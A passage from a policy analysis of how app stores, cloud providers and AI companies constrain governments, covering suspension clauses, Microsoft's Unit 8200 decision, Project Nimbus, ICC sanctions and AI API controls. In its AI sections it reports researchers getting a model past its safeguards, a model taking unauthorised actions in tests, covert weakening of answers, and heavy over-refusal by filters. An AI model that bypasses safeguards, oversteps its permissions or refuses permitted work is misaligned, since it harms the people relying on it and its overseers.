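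### Why stores yield to some governments and resist others

The contact-tracing dispute and the commission that Apple still charges in Europe are evidence that app stores are stronger than states, while the removals, the TikTok law and the Texas law are evidence against it. The outcomes differ partly because the governments asked for different things. Removing one app takes minutes, costs almost no revenue and need not affect users in other countries. An exception for the British contact-tracing app would have encouraged every other government to ask for one, and commission-free links threaten a large source of Apple's income.

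The penalty matters too, but only if the company believes that the government will impose it. Congress wrote an enormous penalty into the TikTok law, and Apple and Google would not rely on a president's promise not to enforce it until they had that promise in writing. The EU could have fined Apple billions but did not. In 2020 France asked Apple for help with Bluetooth but had no law that required it, so France's failure does not prove that a state cannot compel Apple.

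Legal delays favour the app stores. Nearly three years passed between Apple's designation under the DMA and the compromise of August 2026. Texas needed about a year to put its law into effect, even though the courts and the company were both American. A health ministry cannot wait that long in an epidemic, so a store's refusal can decide the outcome before any legislature acts.

Russia got app stores to comply faster than either, by threatening employees. A government that respects its own courts cannot do that, so the easiest forms of compulsion are open mainly to governments with few legal restraints. This comparison rests on a few well-known cases and may exaggerate how often stores give in, because a store's quiet refusal to remove an app rarely makes the news.

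Giving in once can also make the next refusal harder. Apple has built a system that sorts Texans by age and links children to their parents. It can still tell other legislatures that a similar law is unwise or unconstitutional, but it can hardly claim that age checks are technically impossible.

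## Cloud terms of service and the suspension of public bodies

A cloud company seldom reviews what a ministry builds, so it enforces its rules mainly by suspending service. A ministry can move to another cloud, so a suspension does the most harm when it can take effect before the ministry has time to move.

### What the standard contracts allow

The large cloud providers forbid much the same things. Google Cloud bans illegal activity, malware, spam, hacking and violating "the legal rights of others". Microsoft's *For Online Services* also bans violating others' rights, as well as any use that breaks a law or a "governmental order or decree", without specifying which country's law or whose decree. The Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2026) customer agreement, updated in June, likewise requires customers to obey AWS's policies and all applicable laws.

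In each case the provider decides first whether a customer has broken the rules:

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice before suspension | None beyond the suspension notice itself | 24 hours to correct a breach of the usage policy, with exceptions | "Reasonable notice", unless Microsoft believes it must act at once |
| How much it may suspend | Any part or all | Any part or all | The minimum necessary |
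| Closing the account | 30 days' notice, for any reason | 30 days' notice, for any reason | Possible if the customer has not fixed the problem after 60 days |
| Limit on compensation | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |

Google can choose whether to give the 24 hours' warning in its contract before suspending a customer for breaking the usage policy. Clause 3.3 of Google Cloud's terms repeats the ban on breaking that policy, and clause 4.2 allows immediate suspension for any breach of clause 3.3. Clause 3.3 also bans "High Risk Activities", in which a failure would reasonably be expected to cause death or injury. A ministry that ran its ambulance dispatch under these terms would probably be in breach from the first day. Microsoft permits such uses but makes the customer bear the risk.

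AWS can close an account immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". A request is weaker than an order, and the clause does not require it to come from the customer's own government. Customers who leave AWS normally have 30 days to retrieve their data, but those whose accounts AWS closes on this ground do not.

When Google suspends a project, it shuts down the running software and locks the customer out, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*. The customer can appeal through a web page, and a Google employee usually answers within two business days.

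Compensation would rarely cover a public body's losses. Suppose a health ministry pays AWS €1 million a year, and AWS wrongly suspends its appointment system for a week. The ministry could claim no more than €1 million, and AWS excludes liability for downtime beyond any service credits it has promised. For customers in the EU, AWS lifts these limits if it acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

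A court order to restore the service would help more, but the ministry may have to seek it abroad. Under Google's default terms, disputes go to the courts of Santa Clara County, California. For much of Asia and Latin America, the terms require confidential arbitration in the same county, although a customer can still ask another competent court for urgent relief.

### How government contracts differ

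The US federal government has largely removed the suspension clause from its own purchases. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for federal agencies. Its *Commercial Supplier Agreements* clause (2018), still in the GSA manual in June 2026, bars a supplier from unilaterally suspending an agency's service unless the government contract allows it. A supplier that thinks an agency has broken the terms must keep providing the service while it pursues a claim. The supplier also needs the government's agreement to make material changes to its terms.

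According to a notice published by GovInfo, the Contract Disputes Act sets a procedure for disputes between federal agencies and contractors, and contractors must keep working until it ends. Under AWS's standard agreement, by contrast, federal users must stop using the service if its terms conflict with federal law, but under a GSA contract the government's wording prevails.

Elsewhere, contracts often still start from the supplier's terms. Google Cloud (2025) filed its standard terms in G-Cloud, the British government's marketplace for cloud services, and one British contract notice includes Microsoft's standard customer agreement. The government's own contract normally prevails if it conflicts with a supplier's terms, but the supplier's suspension clause may still apply if the government's contract does not cover suspension.

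### WikiLeaks and Parler

Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks on 1 December 2010, days after the site began publishing American diplomatic cables. Staff of Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, had asked Amazon about the site the day before. Amazon denied that the inquiry caused its decision and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. It said that WikiLeaks did not own the rights to the documents and could not have redacted 250,000 of them carefully enough to avoid endangering people.

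AWS suspended Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, on 10 January 2021, four days after the attack on the US Capitol. AWS had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence and given it little more than a day's notice. Parler sued, arguing that the contract entitled it to 30 days. A federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service, noting that Parler had not denied being in breach. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it found another host.

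Neither WikiLeaks nor Parler was a government, so neither case was an override. In the WikiLeaks case, Amazon did what American officials wanted. The Parler case is the more useful precedent for a public body because it shows how little a 30-day clause protects a customer when a separate clause allows immediate suspension.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Three months earlier, Microsoft (2025) had said that its reviews found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. After the Guardian's report, the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the new allegations. On 25 September, while that investigation was still under way, Microsoft announced that it had disabled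 some of the unit's storage and AI services.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees that the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and has applied this principle in every country for more than two decades. He called the decision an enforcement of Microsoft's terms of service. But the February 2025 version of the acceptable-use policy did not mention surveillance. Microsoft may have relied on the policy's broad ban on violating the rights of others, or on a separate document such as its code of conduct for AI. An intelligence agency that read the policy beforehand could not have been certain that Microsoft would apply it this way.

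Microsoft's investigators reviewed the company's own accounts, emails and other business records, but not the recordings, and found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments to the customer. Without a leak, a similar project might have continued. Google reserves a wider right to review customers' data when it investigates a suspected breach of its rules, which would make them easier to enforce but might worry any ministry that stores medical records.

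A state body lost a service under Microsoft's own rule, but this was probably not an override. According to a Guardian report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, intelligence sources said that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to AWS. If it did, Microsoft changed where Israel stored the calls but did not stop Israel from collecting them. EFF, an American digital rights group, had asked Amazon and Google how they met their own human rights promises, and neither gave a substantive answer. The unit therefore had little reason to expect either company to refuse it service as Microsoft had.

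Edelson (2026), in *After the storm around the IDF and 8200*, reported in June that Microsoft would then check security customers worldwide more strictly and give employees new ways to raise concerns. Suspending a customer can also affect people who had no part in the dispute. The Yeshiva World, a small outlet, reported in *EVIDENCE AT RISK* in October 2026 that Microsoft's restrictions were complicating an American prosecution over the attack of 7 October 2023. The defendant was contesting the authentication of six recordings.

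### Project Nimbus

Israel had already secured contractual protection against such decisions from other providers. In 2021 it chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud services to its ministries and armed forces. An Israeli finance ministry lawyer said at the time that the terms would prevent the companies from shutting down services under pressure from a boycott.

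In October 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli partners, +972 Magazine and Local Call, used leaked finance ministry documents to describe the terms in more detail. The contract reportedly bars both companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even when Israel breaks their standard terms. Cutting off access would expose them to financial penalties and legal action.

Under another reported term, if a foreign court demanded Israeli data and barred the company from telling Israel, the company would alert Israel by paying it a sum based on the foreign country's dialling code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). Google and Amazon denied evading their legal obligations. Google has also said that the ministries using Nimbus agreed to follow its terms of service and acceptable-use policy, which is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on enforcing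 them. Outsiders cannot resolve this discrepancy without the full contract.

If the reports are right, Israel avoided the problem by negotiating before it depended on the companies. It had several bidders and a large contract to award, and Microsoft reportedly hurt its own bid by refusing some of the demands. In the United States, procurement law gives similar protection even to a small agency that could never negotiate such terms alone. A small country buying a modest service has neither Israel's bargaining power nor the protection of US procurement law.

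A contract of this kind can override a provider's own rules but not a foreign government's. Google cannot promise Israel that it will disobey an American court or American sanctions. It could use a secret payment to alert Israel to a demand for its data, but it would still have to comply with the demand.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. In November 2024 it issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Donald Trump responded in February 2025 with an order allowing sanctions on the court's staff, and the US first sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies that provide services to a sanctioned person risk heavy penalties.

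The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Many European politicians concluded that Washington could have a public institution's services cut off. Microsoft disputes part of that account, saying that it never ceased or suspended its services to the ICC and was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Its denial covers the court as an institution, so Khan could have lost his account while everyone else kept theirs. The denial does not establish whether Microsoft or the court's administrators disabled his account.

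This was a foreign rule, but it may have left Microsoft some choice. In June 2025 the US sanctioned four of the court's judges, and Microsoft told the New York Times that their accounts remained open. The company also said it had changed its policies to protect customers in such situations. If Microsoft could lawfully keep serving the judges, it is unclear why Khan had to lose his account.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) did not withdraw its warrant because of the sanctions, so losing the account did not override the court's decision, but it did raise the court's costs. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the ICC would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government.

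The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions, but by the end of 2025 the EU had not extended it to the sanctions on the court. An extension would have put Microsoft's European subsidiaries under two conflicting laws, and the parent company would still have had to obey the American one.

### Nayara Energy and the host state

Nayara Energy is an Indian oil company in which Russia's Rosneft owns 49%. It runs a refinery with about 8% of India's refining capacity. The EU sanctioned Nayara in July 2025, and four days later Microsoft cut off the company's email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that no American or Indian law required this, and Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, before the court ruled.

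Microsoft, an American company, briefly applied European sanctions to Nayara, which supplies much of India's fuel, although India does not recognise sanctions imposed outside the United Nations. Nayara is a private company, so no government lost control of its own policy. But an Indian ministry that relied on Nayara's refinery could have been affected without having any contract with Microsoft.

The case also suggests that a provider can be easy to compel when it has customers and assets in the country. A lawsuit apparently did in days what the DMA's procedures against Apple took years to do. Microsoft may instead have concluded that EU law did not apply to its service in India, which would mean it had suspended Nayara out of caution. The case produced no judgment, so the next Indian customer has no precedent to rely on.

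### Europe's response

European governments depend heavily on American clouds. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that European companies held about 15% of the European cloud market, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google held roughly 70%. The ICC case gave governments a concrete reason to pay for alternatives. Vendors call these "sovereign cloud", a term with no settled meaning.

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations, to put that promise in its contracts with European governments, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, as part of a planned €7.8 billion investment. German subsidiaries run it with staff who live in the EU, and Amazon designed it to keep working if it lost its connection to the rest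 of Amazon Web Services.

Some public bodies preferred to leave. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software by October 2025. Its government expected to save over €15 million a year in licence fees, compared with €9 million of one-off spending planned for 2026. On those figures, the investment would pay for itself in about seven months:

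€9 million ÷ €15 million a year = 0.6 years

The calculation leaves out the time staff spend learning new programs, and court employees complained of email faults during the switch. Email and documents are easier to move than a hospital's databases, whose software may depend on functions that only one cloud offers. Denmark's digital ministry and Austria's armed forces also started with office software.

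EU law is making it cheaper to leave a cloud provider. Under the Data Act, in force for most purposes since September 2025, a customer can switch provider after at most two months' notice, normally followed by a 30-day transition. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching. These rules reduce fees and delays, but a ministry must still pay engineers to rewrite its software. Two months is also far longer than the 24 hours in Google's contract, so a ministry needs a second provider ready before any dispute starts.

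In October 2025 the European Commission opened a €180 million tender for its own cloud services that scored providers' sovereignty on eight criteria. Supply chains counted for 20% of the score and exposure to foreign law for 10%. A provider fully subject to American law could in theory still earn the other 90%, although the tender also set minimum levels. European cloud companies objected that this weighting favoured their American rivals.

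The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to set common sovereignty requirements for the clouds that public bodies buy. Supporters hope that guaranteed public demand will let European companies grow. Public bodies would probably pay higher prices for fewer functions, at least at first, and the United States might retaliate. A law aimed specifically at cloud companies could also trigger another clause in Microsoft's terms, which allows the company to change or end a service in a country that imposes requirements on it that do not generally apply to businesses there. Governments that try to compel a provider could therefore also face the cost of leaving it.

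### Does local operation remove the foreign rule?

A data centre in Germany with German staff protects a ministry from some failures, but does not change who owns the company. A foreign government could still demand the ministry's data (the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman described) or have its service suspended (the chokepoint effect).

The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that an American provider controls, wherever it is stored. In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, a director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French public data would never go to the US authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened. A ministry can reduce this risk by encrypting its data and keeping the keys itself, though cloud services usually can't process data that stays encrypted.

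Encryption does not protect a public body from having its cloud service suspended. Most American sanctions do not directly bind a subsidiary incorporated in Europe, but they bind its American parent, which is barred from helping the subsidiary serve a sanctioned customer. The subsidiary needs that help if its parent writes the software. AWS's standard agreement also requires customers everywhere to promise to obey the sanctions rules that apply to an American company, and to confirm that they are not on any government's sanctions list. Microsoft's promise to litigate could delay a ministry's suspension by valuable months, but Microsoft would have to comply if it lost.

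Local ownership of a cloud operator has a greater effect than local staffing. S3NS, a French company controlled by the defence firm Thales, runs Google's technology under its own management. In December 2025 it obtained SecNumCloud, a French security certificate that limits how much of a provider non-European shareholders may own. China has used a similar arrangement for years. The terms for AWS's Beijing region are issued by Sinnet, a Chinese company that Chinese authorities can regulate directly. Sinnet normally gives customers two business days to remove prohibited content before it may remove the content itself.

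An order from Washington could stop Google from supplying updates to S3NS, though it would not bind S3NS as it would bind Google. S3NS could probably keep existing services running for some time, but they would become steadily more dangerous to use without security patches. A ministry would therefore have months to find another provider instead of hours. Running open-source software on its own machines would end the ministry's dependence on Google's updates, but it would have to maintain the software itself and would still buy most of its advanced chips from American companies.

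## How AI companies govern use through their APIs

Cloud companies rarely look at what a ministry does on their servers, but an AI company processes every request and answer, so it can apply its rules to each one.

Take an invented benefits agency in a European country that hears appeals from people whose disability claims it has turned down. It builds its appeals service on an American company's model. The model helps claimants write their appeals, sorts their medical evidence and drafts a summary for the caseworker, about 100,000 times a year. Nine controls affect what the agency can do with the model. Companies differ, but the usual position is roughly this:

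| Control | Who sets it | Can a government customer negotiate it? | Can the customer see it working? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release of the model | The company, sometimes under government pressure | Rarely | Yes, though the reasons may stay private |
| Account and identity checks | The company, sometimes because a law requires them | Partly | Yes |
| Regional and ownership limits | The company or its home government | Rarely | Mostly, because companies publish the rule |
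| Usage policy | The company | Sometimes | Yes, the text is public |
| Filters | The company | Only through a programme for vetted users | Partly: a block may show, but its threshold does not |
| Trained refusals | The company, during training | Hardly, once the model exists | Not reliably |
| Monitoring | The company | Sometimes, or by choosing another model | No |
| Suspension | The company or a government | Sometimes | Yes, though perhaps without a reason |
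| Retirement | The company | A large customer may get more time | Yes, if the company gives notice |

### Getting access

The company first decides whether to sell a model at all. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported Anthropic's 30 November announcement that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. If a benefits agency had planned its service around a new model that reads doctors' handwriting well, it might have to launch with the old one and accept only typed letters. Patients whose doctors still write by hand would then wait longer because of a decision made outside government.

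When a benefits agency opens an account, the AI company may ask who will use the service. If the company's terms admit only adults, a 17-year-old with a right to disability benefit cannot use the service and has to appeal by post. Nationality became an issue in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. An agency that checked might have to turn away foreign residents who have the same right of appeal as citizens.

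Regional limits can also depend on who owns the customer. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the company no longer serves organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places such as China, wherever those organisations operate. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data with intelligence services. It also feared distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. RTÉ notes that OpenAI does not offer its products in China either.

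The agency may run into this rule through a contractor. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 70% of the firm that runs the agency's call centre. Multiplying the stakes gives 42%, which is under the limit. But Anthropic's rule also covers organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported country, and the Chinese company controls both firms, so the call centre would probably lose access to the model. The agency would then have to replace the contractor or let its staff answer calls without the model, and an AI company would have influenced a public procurement decision.

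The usage policy limits what the service may do. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions about essential government services without human review. If parliament told the agency to grant an appeal automatically whenever the original refusal rested on an arithmetic error, such a policy would still require a caseworker to check each one. The agency has too few caseworkers, so claimants would wait months for money that parliament wanted them to have at once. The company wrote its rule to protect people from wrongful refusals by a machine, but here it would delay payments. If every suitable company had the same rule, it would be an override of parliament's instruction.

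Public bodies can sometimes get an exception. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions made for some government customers in 2024, though the company kept its bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation campaigns and malicious cyber operations. The Pentagon and Anthropic later had a dispute over limits of this kind. A benefits agency that wants to correct errors in its own calculations should find it easier to get an exception.

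### What happens to a request

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company filters requests. A classifier, a smaller AI system that runs alongside the main model, checks the user's requests and the model's output. It blocks requests that are clearly dangerous, ambiguous ones that could serve either attack or defence, and some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin, because someone who gets slightly past the filter will usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and expected the false alarms to frustrate users.

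Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 redirected certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This could affect a farmworker appealing a decision on his claim that pesticides damaged his nerves. To summarise his evidence, the model has to explain how organophosphate pesticides affect the body, and nerve gas works in much the same way. If a filter blocks the request, his caseworker gets a weaker summary or none, while a claim about a bad back is unaffected.

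An average can hide this problem. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the switch to the weaker model. But DeepLearning.AI's *Issue 358* (2026) reports that the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On one set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93% to 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as errors. At a 5% rate, 5,000 of the agency's 100,000 appeals would be affected, and these might include almost everyone with a chemical injury.

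Whether the agency notices depends partly on how it connects to the model. The API refused flagged requests to Fable 5 unless the customer had switched on the weaker model as a fallback. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the weaker model answered automatically and the switch appeared only in a separate log. *Issue 358* reports that Anthropic at first secretly weakened Fable 5's answers to people it detected doing research on language models, then made these interventions visible after a backlash. If a company secretly weakened answers about some appeals, the agency would see only that some drafts were poor.

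Refusals that a company trains into the model are even harder to detect, because they look like any other answer. A claimant with severe depression may tell the assistant that she has thought about ending her life. A model trained to reply with a crisis line number may do so and leave her statement out of the appeal, although it is important evidence for her claim. The agency could probably fix this by giving the model clearer instructions, but first it would have to notice that appeals about mental illness were failing more often.

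### Monitoring, suspension and retirement

Anthropic required every Fable 5 customer to let it keep their data for 30 days. The company explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it used the data to study and counter jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. If national law forbids suppliers to keep medical records, a benefits agency would have to leave medical evidence out of a service built on Fable 5, making the service much less useful to disabled people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions.

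Customers have had more choice since then. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Claude Opus 5 as a model without data retention. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 gave business customers new protections that Anthropic considers equivalent to keeping no data but that still let the company police misuse. A public body may therefore get better privacy terms by choosing another model than by negotiating.

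The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models shows how quickly a model can become unavailable. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter ordering it to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every customer. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

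For a European agency, the order was a foreign rule. The order did not cover American citizens, but an American agency lost the models too because Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers who got Fable 5 to find software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic says that weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, the order did very little to limit what attackers could do.

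If claimants had 14 days to appeal, some would have missed the deadline during the shutdown, and a minister would have had to extend it or let them lose their right to appeal. But Anthropic's other models kept working, so an agency that had already tested its service on Opus 4.8 could have switched to it the same evening.

Companies give more warning before retiring a model, but retirement can change decisions permanently. If the old model marks 30% of appeals as strong enough for a fast track and its replacement marks 25%, 5,000 fewer people a year would get the fast track, even though the law hasn't changed. The agency can detect this by running old appeals through both models, but it can't keep using the old model if the company stops running it.

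### Which governments got the restricted models

Some models never reach general release, so the company has to choose who may use them. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with a preview of Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Anthropic gave the preview to 12 American technology companies and 40 other organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the preview, and only Germany's confirmed that it was even in talks with Anthropic.

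*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* recounts how the European Commission tried for weeks to get access and failed. Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing its own cybersecurity model with the Commission's AI Office and European governments and businesses. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join Glasswing. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) describes its expansion to organisations in 15 more countries, with NATO among the new members.

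Nine days after that report, the American order closed Mythos 5 to all of them. On 26 June, Washington let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, before Fable 5 returned for everyone. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had tested Mythos 5 and reported that the model took unauthorised actions in some runs, but nothing shows that Anthropic withheld the new model for that reason.

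None of this clearly meets the conditions for an override. The Commission had a substitute from OpenAI, and the British institute lost a chance to test a model but changed no policy. But early access lets a government find and repair flaws in its own networks before attackers can use a similar model. The United States is in the best position to get it. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to let the Commerce Department assess early versions of their models, and Anthropic made a similar promise in June. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups complained that the federal government was getting priority access through a confidential process. Because the process is confidential, a European ministry cannot learn from it how long it will have to wait for access.

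### How this differs from exposure notification

An AI company can see far more of a government's work than Apple and Google could in 2020. Apple and Google had to trust health authorities to delete patients' keys, but the company that supplies the benefits agency receives the text of each appeal. It can therefore automatically enforce some rules in its usage policy that Apple would have had to rely on a contract to enforce.

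An AI company can also change its rules faster. The epidemiologists who wanted daily exposure totals in 2020 had to wait for new phone software. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks and could apply it to all Fable 5 users at once, because it runs on the company's servers. That speed helps the company fix a filter that blocks the farmworker by mistake, but the agency's tests may be out of date soon after it completes them. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users thought Fable 5 performed worse within days of its return.

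The agency can leave its provider much more easily than the British health service could, because no ministry could replace its citizens' iPhones. The agency can move to an open-weight model on its own machines, and can retrain that model if it refuses too many requests.

### What it would cost to leave

In June 2026 Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was the highest-scoring American open-weight model on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from ten tests. *Issue 358* reports that it scored 47.7 and Fable 5 scored 64.9. Companies hosting Nemotron charged a median of $0.60 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sent and $2.60 per million that the model wrote. Forrester gives Fable 5's prices as $10 and $50, so Nemotron cost about 6% as much.

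The index does not measure benefits work, but these figures give a rough estimate of the agency's exit cost if each point of difference means one more failure per hundred appeals. The other numbers are invented: the agency pays €300,000 a year for the closed model, and staff who cost €40 an hour spend half an hour on each appeal that the model gets wrong.

- Saving on the model: €300,000 − €18,000 = €282,000
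- Extra failures: 100,000 × (64.9% − 47.7%) = 17,200 appeals
- Extra staff time: 17,200 × 0.5 hours × €40 = €344,000
- Net cost of leaving: €344,000 − €282,000 = €62,000 a year

If staff could correct each failure in less than about 24 minutes, the agency would save money by leaving. But this estimate uses the price of a hosted copy, and running the model on the agency's own machines could cost more. The agency would also have to pay to move and test the service, and for staff to keep the model secure. The estimate also assumes that caseworkers notice every mistake, and claimants would bear the consequences of any they miss.

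The gap depends on which models and tests are compared. China's Kimi K2.6, the leading open-weight model on the same index, scored 53.9, so an agency that ruled out Chinese models would have given up more performance. On the tax test in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which is closer to a benefits agency's work, Mistral Large 4 scored 0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1.2%, but Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon scored only 3.2%. The agency can learn more by testing the models it might use on a few hundred of its own old appeals.

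A benefits agency that uses a closed model for appeals could make it easier to leave its provider by training a small open-weight model on the answers the closed model has already given. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, and it is unclear whether an in-house appeals model would count as competing. A government building a general model for its national language would find it harder to argue that its model did not compete. Andrew Ng, who leads DeepLearning.AI, compared Anthropic's limits on building rival models to Microsoft forbidding people to write competing software with its tools. Anthropic's worry about military rivals is a fair reason to stop some customers from training models on its outputs, but it hardly applies to a benefits agency.

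### What governments can do in return

The EU has the broadest legal powers over these companies. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers can keep an unsafe model out of Europe, but they do not let the Commission order a company to keep a model available, so they would be little help to the benefits agency if a company threatened to withdraw one.

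The United States has relied more on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text that calls for four layers of checks on the companies, including outside assessments and supervision by independent board members. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the draft and that the text contained no penalties or dates. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to the accord but did not sign it.

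Deadlines for AI companies' safety commitments were set in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

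Anthropic has asked for binding law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would have to obey such a law along with its rivals. After the June order, the company also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The order did not go through such a process, but it had far more immediate effect than the accord because Anthropic obeyed it the same day.

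These measures all concern model safety, and none lets the agency contest a filter that blocks the farmworker's appeal. Government pressure can also make filters stricter. The classifier that Anthropic trained to get the June order lifted blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The classifier applies to Fable 5 customers in every country, including countries whose governments never asked for it.

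## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to lift two restrictions on how the US military could use its Claude models, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon turned to rival suppliers and declared Anthropic a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether it could make that declaration.

### Two limits and "all lawful uses"

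US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had a looser usage policy than the commercial models. The Pentagon could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

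Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two bans. Claude Gov ran on government systems, where the company could not read prompts, change the model, or switch it off. Anthropic therefore saw far less of its customer's work than an AI company normally sees through an API, and had to trust the Pentagon to follow the contract.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses", which would let the Pentagon use Claude for anything legal, regardless of Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except the two bans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would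 have breached his policy.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two bans on different grounds. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, an objection that better models might one day remove. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, so this objection gets stronger as models improve. For example, American agencies can lawfully buy commercial records of people's movements, and a model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone.

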